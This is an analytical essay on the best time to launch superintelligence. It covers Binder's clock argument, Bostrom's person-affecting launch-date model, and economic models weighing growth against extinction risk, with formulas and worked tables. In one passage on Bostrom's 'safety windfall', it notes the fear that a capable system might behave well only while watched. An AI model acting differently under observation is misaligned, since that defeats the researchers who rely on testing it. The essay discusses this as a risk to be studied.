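Even fairly strict regulation would leave a large background hazard. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Two rivals that stayed just under this limit would together produce a background hazard of about 24% a year. If safety progress reduced deployment risk by 10% a year, the acceptable deployment risk would be 71%, so a developer whose system had a 50% chance of killing everyone should launch it immediately. If deployment risk instead fell by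 8.3% a month, the pace at which safety research removes hazard in Gan's scenario, the developer should wait about eleven months and launch at 19%. Either launch would far exceed the 1% limit, so it would be inconsistent for a developer to assume that the rule restrains its rivals and then use the remaining risk to justify breaking the rule itself.

The clock argument also needs the launch to stop the rivals. Suppose that an aligned system leaves a background hazard of ℓ instead of removing it all. Over a fixed period of Y years, the chance of success is

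V(T) = p(T) × exp(−L × T − ℓ × (Y − T))

The part of this that depends on T is p(T) × exp(−(L − ℓ) × T). So Binder's rule should use L − ℓ, the part of the hazard that deployment would remove, in place of L. If L is 5% and an aligned system would bring it down to 4%, the developer should act as if the background hazard were 1%, which means waiting 17 years and accepting a risk of 9%. If deployment wouldn't restrain rivals at all, the hazard they create is no reason to deploy sooner.

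McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, eliminate all remaining risks. That may be right for a system far beyond human ability. But a developer racing against close rivals would probably have a system only slightly better than theirs, and would have to be willing to use it against them. Seth Herd worries that decent owners would hesitate longest to do so. A launch could even make things worse by showing competitors what is possible or helping them copy the system.

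The argument also treats L as independent of the developer's behaviour, when L may partly be a reaction to it. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices depended on relative positions in the race, not on the level of risk. If real companies behave like that, a developer that pulls ahead to launch safely makes its rivals more reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect in the other direction and finds that when one laboratory holds back, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

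The best date can change a good deal even if the background hazard depends only partly on what the developer does. Suppose three of the five percentage points of hazard exist only because this developer is racing. If it follows the clock argument and takes the 5% as given, it launches after four years, partly to avoid a risk it creates itself, and its overall chance of success is 54%. If it drops out of the race and L falls to 2%, the best date is eleven years away, the acceptable risk is 17%, and the chance of success is 67%.

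So the clock argument is valid for a developer if launching would end the danger from others and holding back would not reduce that danger. Few developers could show that they meet both conditions, and the most reckless may be the most likely to believe that they do.

### Risk compensation

So far L has been the chance per year that humanity dies out. Binder points out that most actors also care about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, and these can end in many ways that humanity would survive. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own background hazard at 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%. At a safety progress rate of 10%, it would deploy once the risk fell to 9%, while the best threshold for humanity is 1%.

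This creates what Binder calls a risk compensation effect, in which spreading a safety technique can increase the total danger. Publishing the technique lowers everybody's deployment risk. But if it brings the selfish government's risk to between 1% and 9%, the government now has a reason to deploy, even though humanity would be better off if it waited.

The effect is weaker than it first seems, because the government would eventually have launched without the technique. Suppose the deployment risk is 40% today. Without the technique, the government launches in about 15 years, when the risk has fallen to 9%. If the technique cuts the risk to 8% now, the government launches today. Humanity is slightly better off, because the deployment risk is lower and it avoids 15 years of background hazard.

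Publishing the technique does harm only if someone more careful would otherwise deploy first. Suppose there is also a laboratory that already has the technique, has a deployment risk of 3%, and plans to wait until the risk falls to 1%. That takes eleven years, so the laboratory would launch before the government, and humanity's chance of success would be 98%. If the laboratory publishes, the government launches at once and the chance is 92%. Publishing would instead raise the chance, to 99.5%, if the technique were good enough to cut the government's risk to 0.5%.

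Lower prices for inputs such as computing power can have similarly mixed effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that the effect on their safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra compute. Under many settings of the model, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the less safety-conscious developer, because the careful one gives up less safety to compete. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a technique needs to know how much it would reduce the least careful developer's risk, and what that developer would do next.

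## The best deployment date for people alive today

Binder's rule depends only on whether humanity survives, so it gives no weight to someone who dies of cancer the year before an AI system finds a cure. Bostrom's 2026 working paper is about such deaths. He adopts a person-affecting standard, judging a launch date only by its effects on people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including the possibility that we live in a simulation and the moral status of digital minds.

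### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. People would still die in accidents and epidemics, but their risk of death would no longer rise with age. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

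If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below 97%.

The 1,400 years are speculative. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that Bostrom offers no clinical evidence that anyone could live that long. But the result doesn't depend much on the figure. If an aligned superintelligence had only a 10% chance of delivering such lives, and otherwise left people with their 40 years, success would still be worth 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 77%. The break-even risk falls further if the gain is certain to be small. Bostrom puts it at 33% if people get 60 years instead of 40, or 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

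The 97% figure only compares launching now with never launching. At that risk, an immediate launch gives 42 expected years of life, from a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of none. If safety researchers could remove 5% of the remaining risk each year, people would do far better to wait 22 years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives about 570 expected years. The go/no-go result is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't support launching at once.

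Risk here means the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, plausibly 100%. For it to be 100%, the survivors must gain at least as many years in total as the dead lose, but people living under an AI that doesn't share their goals might gain none.

### The best date

The choice of a date needs a few more symbols:

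- t is the number of years until launch.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If each year's work removes a fraction f of the remaining risk, r = −ln(1 − f).

A person's expected remaining years are then

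E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 × t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × exp(−r × t)) / m1

The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies three things together: the chance of living until the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Setting the slope of E to zero gives the risk at which it is best to launch,

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and the time it takes to get there,

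t* = (1/r) × ln( p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

For a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, r is 0.0513. The expression inside the logarithm is 0.5 × 0.0763 / 0.0243, or 1.57. The logarithm of that is 0.452, and dividing by r gives 8.8 years. The next table adds a slower and a faster rate of safety progress. All three rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

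| Risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of dying before launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% | 774 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 9% | 1,231 |

An immediate launch would give 700 expected years in every row. The long wait in the middle row adds only about a tenth to that, while the shorter wait in the last row adds much more.

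From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is 7 to 8% a year. As in Binder's model, very slow progress shortens the wait because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 1% a year, the first year's research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 50.5%, a proportional gain of 1%, while 2.5% of people died. If progress is below 2.3% a year, it is best to launch at once. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because research soon removes most of the risk. At 50% a year, the risk has fallen to 3.4% after 3.9 years. Research is then removing about 2.3 percentage points a year, which only just makes up for the deaths, and it would remove less the next year.

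If a successful launch ended death altogether, m1 would be zero and the best risk would be

P* = m0 / (m0 + r)

This is L/(L + g) from Binder's model, with the death rate m0 in place of the background hazard L, and r in place of the safety progress rate g. If life after launch were endless, only the chance of surviving until launch and through it would matter, because the years lived before launch would be negligible in comparison. Lives of 1,400 years come close to that limit. In the 5% case, replacing them with endless lives would raise the acceptable risk only from 32% to 33% and shorten the wait from 8.8 years to 8.2.

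The models therefore disagree about the date mainly because they use different background hazards. Someone who counts only human extinction, and puts its yearly chance without AI at 0.1%, would wait 64 years in the 5% case and launch at a 2% risk. Someone whose own chance of dying is 2.5% a year would launch 55 years sooner.

### The death rate

The constant death rate is the weakest of Bostrom's inputs. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it makes too many people die early. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the roughly eight billion people now alive. That is less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people's deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than he assumes.

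The formula for P* still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the rate at the moment of launch. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best plan in the 5% case is to wait 27 years and launch at a risk of 12%. People alive today will age during that time and their death rate will rise, so the best wait is between nine and 27 years. Even in the 1% case, launching at once is no longer best, because the acceptable risk today would be 40%, which is below the starting risk of 50%.

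### Impatience, quality of life and caution

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Some people care less about later years simply because they are later. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, ρ, usually set at 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, and the present 40 to 18. The break-even risk in the go/no-go model then falls from 97% to 44%. The potential gain from a launch is much smaller, but a launch still puts the near future at risk, so the best date moves later.

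In Binder's model, where all the value came after launch, discounting brought the date forward instead. Bostrom reproduces this effect when he lets life after the launch be better as well as longer. If q0 is the quality of life before launch and q1 the quality after it, his results can be combined as

P* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ) × q0/q1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

When q0 and q1 are equal, the discount rate cancels out of the numerator but remains in the denominator, so discounting lowers the acceptable risk. When q1 is much larger than q0, the discount rate also increases the numerator. In the 5% case, if life after launch were twice as good as life before it, adding a 3% discount rate would shorten the wait from 8.5 years to 5.7.

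A better life after launch always brings the best date forward, but P* can't rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), however good that life is. At a 3% discount rate, this limit is 52% when safety progress is 5% a year and 7% when it is 50%. No quality of life after launch would justify launching today at a 50% risk if researchers could halve that risk within a year.

The last variant concerns caution. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them on the spot, although on average it costs them nothing. To represent this, he gives x discounted, quality-adjusted years a value in proportion to

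x^(1 − γ)

where γ measures aversion to risk. Studies of how people value length of life suggest values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as the middle case. Greater caution moves the date later.

The table starts from a 50% risk and adds one change at a time. The risk at launch is in brackets. The waits in the first and last columns are Bostrom's, and those in the middle column come from applying his formulas to a rate of 5%.

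| Assumptions | 1% progress a year | 5% progress a year | 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | At once (50%) | 8.8 years (32%) | 3.9 years (3.4%) |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 29 years (37%) | 15 years (23%) | 3.9 years (3.2%) |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | At once (50%) | 5.7 years (37%) | 3.2 years (5.3%) |
| Adding moderate caution | 4.4 years (48%) | 9.1 years (31%) | 3.6 years (4.1%) |

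These changes matter little when safety progress is fast, but they can move the best date by decades when it is slow. The date then depends heavily on the discount rate, which is little more than a matter of taste.

The caution in the last row is also rather mild. With γ at 0.26, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying at once in exchange for doubling their (discounted) years if they survive. Even at 0.35, the most cautious value, they would accept a 36% chance. Many people who turn down the coin flip would presumably turn down those odds too. Bostrom took the values from research on ordinary health choices, and values that fit a choice between 10 and 15 years may not fit one between 40 and 1,400. He also tries a second utility function, which makes people more cautious as the possible gain grows. The two functions give broadly similar dates, but the second can lead to much longer waits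 when the discount rate is low and the improvement in quality is large.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date differs greatly between people, which an average hides. In the 5% case, somebody with ten years left to live should want a launch today, at a risk of 50%. For somebody with 60 years left, the same formula gives a wait of about 15 years and a risk of 23%. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts are real. Old, sick, poor and unhappy people have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

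The conflict is sharper than those figures suggest, because a young person's risk of death rises with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate assumed for everyone after a successful launch. If launching now carries a 50% risk of death and safety work removes 5% of that risk each year, waiting one year reduces this person's chance of dying in the launch by 2.5 percentage points and adds a 0.07% chance of dying before it. If they care only about length of life, they should want to wait until they are much older or the launch risk is tiny.

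Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this brings the best date forward, because the worst off tend to benefit most from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that this only narrows the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries, so poorer people can still expect to die sooner.

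How far priority moves the date depends on how lifespan itself enters the reckoning of who is badly off. He considers four views.

| Who is better off, other things equal | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|
| People with more years still to come | Earlier |
| People who have already lived longer | Later |
| People with a longer total lifespan | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who reach about seventy, with little gain after that | Considerably later |

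Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, and both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim merely because the child has lived for less time so far.

The fourth view, which he calls the "full cup", threatens his conclusion most. On this view, the old have little to gain from centuries of extra life, and the young could lose an ordinary lifespan. He thinks people find it attractive because old age today brings illness, loneliness and the loss of independence, all of which a successful superintelligence could remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence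 that people still want to live at 80, but much weaker evidence about whether an eight-hundredth year is worth as much as an eightieth.

Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for one another on their preferred launch date to roughly cancel out. An old person may want to delay the launch to make it safer for a grandchild, while the grandchild may want it sooner for the grandparent's sake.

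### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

All the versions so far assume that somebody could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom relaxes both in his multiphase model. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can probe how it fails, raise its abilities slowly, build oversight around it and use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first, so he divides the pause into four stages: a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the Phase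 1 rate, and then very slow progress for as long as the pause lasts.

The rule for P* still applies at each stage, with r set to the current rate of progress. As progress slows, the acceptable risk rises. In the next table, safety work removes risk at 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the following year, 10% a year for several years after that, and 1% a year from then on. These rates are invented and are not a forecast. The death rate is 2.5%, as in the basic model, with no discounting or difference in quality.

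| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% |

Three of the five pauses end exactly when progress slows down. The best time to launch therefore depends less on reaching a particular level of risk than on noticing when further research is no longer worth the wait. Bostrom, using different rates in eight scenarios, likewise finds that the best pause is often months or a few years.

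These pauses are short because of the windfall. Without it, if progress ran at 10% a year from the moment AGI was ready, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be 9.4 years instead of 15 months. Nobody knows how large the windfall would be. If a capable system behaves well only while people are watching it, as Yudkowsky fears, studying it could make researchers more confident without making the launch much safer.

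Bostrom next lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1. In many of his scenarios, it is then best to reach AGI sooner than by default, because this brings forward the period in which safety work is most productive. Hence his motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it at scale.

Suppose, using invented rates, that AGI is five years away by default, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until AGI is ready. Launching after those five years and a 15-month pause would carry an 8% risk. If developers could have AGI today and paused for the same 15 months, the risk would be 14%. In the basic model the faster plan is still better, giving 1,167 expected years instead of 1,104, because nearly 12% of people would die in the extra five years.

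At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the ranking reverses, with the slower plan giving about 1,227 expected years and the faster one 1,192. Applying the 3% discount rate and assuming life is twice as good after launch, as Bostrom does, makes the faster plan better again. The case for hurrying to AGI here depends on how impatient people are for a better life, because the deaths that delay would cause aren't enough to justify it.

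The advice to hurry also assumes that developers can speed up Phase 1 without making the final system more dangerous. If they skip work that would have shown them what to look for in Phase 2, the pause will start at a higher risk or produce a smaller windfall. The advice to pause is more secure because it requires only a period in which risk falls much faster than people die, which even a modest windfall would provide.

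Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date, and he lists many ways an attempt to impose a pause could backfire. In a further version of the model, the launch date depends on test results, so it isn't fixed in advance.

### Life extension without AI

The argument for an early launch is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* mentions other approaches that researchers are already pursuing, such as drugs that clear worn-out cells and attempts to reset cells to a younger state. If any of these worked well, people alive today would lose less by waiting.

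Bostrom agrees, and imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. No more people would die during those 50 years than during a wait of less than ten years today. Waiting could make sense even before the breakthrough arrived, because expecting it would already raise the life expectancy that a launch puts at risk.

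In the extreme case, ordinary medicine alone would lower the death rate to 0.07% a year. If only length of life counted, P* would be zero, and people should wait for as long as safety research kept reducing the risk. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, there would still be a reason to go ahead. In the 5% case, the best wait would lengthen from 5.7 years to 19. Bostrom finds a smaller effect in the multiphase model, where most of the safety gains come early in the pause and further waiting achieves little.

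He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. New treatments, by contrast, would have to go through clinical trials before they reached most of the world. In his scenarios, doubling the death rate at the start of Phase 2 shortens the best pause only modestly.

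A smaller gain from superintelligence would also delay the launch. If a successful launch gave people 200 years instead of 1,400, the wait in the 5% case would lengthen from 8.8 years to about 13. If it gave them only 60, the wait would be 30 years. The assumed lifespan affects the best launch date more than it affects whether to launch at all, but only when that lifespan is modest.

### Future generations

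A launch that kills everyone also prevents all future lives, and the person-affecting standard gives those lives no weight. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* recounts a *Wired* interview in which the journalist Steven Levy challenged Bostrom's argument that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies anyway, as people always have. Levy replied that if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody else would be born. Bostrom said that he had long been concerned with that, but that "in this paper, I'm looking at a different question".

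That is a fair defence of the paper, but it is also a reason not to treat the paper's dates as all-things-considered advice, as Bostrom says in the version he posted online. He had planned to analyse the best date for reducing existential risk as well, but left that out because the text was already so long. By his earlier astronomical waste argument, that date would probably be much later.

Somebody who cares about both living people and humanity's future needs a way to weigh them. Suppose a decision-maker gives equal weight to a living person's chance of reaching a successful launch and to humanity's chance of doing so. With a background extinction hazard of 0.1% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best plan is to wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. The best wait would be 8 years if only the living person's chance counted, and 64 years if only humanity's did. Somebody who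 counts each potential future life as much as a present one would wait very close to 64 years.

### High risks and consent

Bostrom begins his paper with critics who ask whether it would be "wildly irresponsible" to expose the whole species to even a one in ten chance of annihilation. He answers that the alternative isn't safe either. He prefers a comparison with heart surgery to the usual one with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is in no danger.

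He made a similar case in an episode of *The a16z Show* released on 19 November 2026. NDTV quotes him as saying that without ageing, life expectancy would be "on the order of 1,200, maybe 1,400 years or so". IBTimes UK reports that he called this "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". РБК-Україна's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років* explains that he thought people would probably also find ways to prevent accidents and other deaths. РБК-Україна also reports that he called the choice between speed and safety difficult and said it depends on many factors. He said more time could make the system safer, but millions of people die in every year of delay.

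This answers anyone who treats doing nothing as free of risk. It doesn't show that a 10% risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much people value very long lives. In the go/no-go model, refusing a 10% risk means valuing 1,400 years at less than 1.11 times the value of 40. Somebody who holds the full-cup view might well do that, but for most other people it would be a strange preference, unless they also doubt that the long lives would ever come. Bostrom writes in one version of the paper that it becomes "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the other only that it becomes "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the conclusion depends so much on invented rates and a hypothetical medicine.

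Another objection is that a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived for decades, for the sake of longer lives for others. Most people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. A model that adds up life-years doesn't distinguish between killing people and failing to save them, so it can't account for this objection.

The surgery comparison partly answers this objection. In the transplant case, the surgeon chooses one person to die for the benefit of others, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the same risk for the same possible gain. That is much more like operating on each person for their own good, so the objection would be much weaker if everyone's prospects really did improve.

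An early launch doesn't improve everyone's prospects. A healthy 20-year-old would face a large risk of death now in return for something that would mostly still be available later, at better odds. The people with the most to gain from launching now are those who can't wait. Launching at the date that is best on average therefore risks the lives of the young partly for the benefit of the old. Bostrom describes this conflict and handles it by weighting people's interests, which assumes that it is acceptable to trade one person's risk of death against another's gain.

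Heart patients also decide for themselves whether to have the operation, whereas a laboratory or government that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. The model leaves out consent, and no choice of m0 or r could account for it. Voting or some other collective decision might provide consent, though the losing side would still face a risk it had rejected.

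## How much extinction risk economic growth can justify

Transformative AI might make people much wealthier as well as longer-lived. Several economists have modelled a planner who wants to maximise total well-being and can speed up growth in consumption (the goods and services people use) at some risk of human extinction. How much risk the planner should accept depends less on how fast the economy would grow than on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have a lot.

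### The curvature of utility

Economists measure how well off somebody is by utility. Each extra dollar usually adds less utility than the one before, and the curvature of utility, γ, describes how fast extra consumption loses value. A standard formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + ln c when γ is 1. Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. (Bostrom's γ measured caution about years of life, not consumption.)

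In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Typical American figures are about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. This makes utility today 6 whether γ is 1 or 2, and for γ = 2 the utility formula is 7 − 1/c. The table shows the break-even extinction risk for a single jump in consumption, 1 − 6/u, where u is utility after the jump.

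| Consumption after the jump | Utility if γ = 1 | Tolerable risk | Utility if γ = 2 | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 55 times today's | 10.0 | 40% | 6.98 | 14% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

If γ is 2, utility can't rise above 7, so even limitless wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

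The ceiling may not be fixed, however. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Tom Houlden, 2024) mentions an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products let a very rich person live better today than any amount of money could have allowed a thousand years ago. If AI raised ū as well as consumption, growth could be worth more than the table suggests.

### Jones's results

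In Jones's simpler model, each year of running an AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. One more year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate g exceeds the yearly risk δ multiplied by v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when

v = g / δ

which is 10 in this case. The value of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, a 57% rise is enough, which takes 4.5 years at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a risk of 2%.

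If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and the planner should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones calls both rates "completely made up". The answer also varies from person to person. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, so they would accept the AI even at a 2% risk.

In his richer model, which is closer to a launch decision, the planner either deploys the AI now, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never deploys it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest risk the planner should accept.

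| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, unlimited consumption justifies a 7.1% risk here and 14% in the small calculation above. The figure here is lower because ordinary growth would eventually bring part of the same gain without the AI.

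Lower mortality makes so much difference because it adds years of life, and a ceiling on the utility of consumption doesn't limit the value of those years. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and deaths add another 1%. Halving mortality cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady level of well-being worth a third more. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction, even with no gain in consumption.

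When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, so that the planner cares more about the future, the tolerable risk for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, but with halved mortality it rises from 30% to 91%. A planner who barely discounts the future greatly values longer lives for all later generations. Like Bostrom's 97%, the 91% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching.

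### When a pause buys safety

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden adds the option to delay to the switch-off model, and 2% growth whenever the AI isn't running. For an AI that brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the 2% growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 if utility is almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01). If γ is 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

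Houlden then considers a six-month pause before deploying an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, pausing lowers welfare by up to roughly 0.4% because it delays the growth. It raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes the larger cut in risk. The biggest gain is 3.27%. He also calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported a coding error in those results. With the corrected code, some pause is best in some cases.

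Jones's now-or-never model can also include a deployment risk that falls over time. Suppose, as an illustration, that the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that a successful launch brings unlimited consumption, γ is 2, and the other inputs are Jones's. The best plan is then to wait about 81 years and launch at a risk of 0.8%. This is only about 0.1% better than never launching, because by then ordinary growth has brought most of the gain. If the launch also halves mortality, the best wait falls to roughly 35 years and the risk at launch rises to 8.5%. So the case for launching within a few decades comes mainly from longer lives, as in Bostrom's model, and much less from growth.

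### Growiec and Prettner's lower tolerances

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also compare a world with transformative AI to one without it, where growth stays at 1.75% a year. In their model, AI can make growth explode only by taking over the main economic and political decisions, and if it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. They calculate the highest chance of misalignment that a planner should accept.

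| Curvature γ | Growth with AI | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0006% | 0.0009% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In their preferred case, with a γ of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the justifiable extinction risk is 0.28%. They conclude that a planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

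The figures for γ above 1 are far below Jones's, probably because of how the model values life today. Its utility is zero at subsistence, and the results in the table all fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. It looks as if consumption was entered in dollars a year, with subsistence set at one dollar. People today would then be so close to the upper bound on utility that growth could add almost nothing. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life, the tolerable risk would be about 16% in the preferred case and about 8% at γ = 2, so bounded utility would still lower it a great deal, but not to a fraction of a per cent.

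The same problem affects their result for an AI that is certain to cause extinction at a later date. In the preferred case, the planner accepts such an AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With Jones's value of life, about 63 years would be enough.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even at γ = 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up that loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. On the same assumptions, the planner would wait about eight years for a safe system instead of accepting the 10% risk now. Growiec and Prettner argue from such results that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion doesn't depend on their very low estimates of how much extinction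 risk is tolerable.

### Growing through the time of perils

All these models either assume that a world without AI has no risk of extinction or include any other risk in the discount rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that people may be living in a "time of perils", in which technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the yearly risk at first, but, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, it could also shorten this period.

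Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work this out for a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, total hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

because 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed halves the hazard from every level passed through.

Suppose that at today's pace the world faces an extinction risk of 0.2% a year for 20 years, then 1% a year for another 20, then none. The total risk is 21%. If the world passes through both periods twice as fast, with the same annual risks, the total falls to 11%. Yet speeding up would look like a mistake for years, because after two decades the cumulative risk is 11% in the faster world and only 4% in the slower one.

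Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain in this model, because any constant hazard eventually causes one. If no level of technology is safe, catastrophe is also certain however fast the economy grows, so faster growth lowers the risk only if technology eventually becomes safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that economic growth can eventually lower existential risk. As people get richer, giving up some consumption matters less to them and their lives become worth more, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. The hazard can then rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". This requires the marginal utility of consumption to fall fast enough as people get richer, which is also why Jones's planner refuses a gamble for growth. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy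 and safety research has steeply diminishing returns.

The argument applies to balanced acceleration, in which protective technology speeds up as much as dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology speeds up but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI could be such a case if capability research accelerates and alignment research doesn't.

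### Risk from experiments

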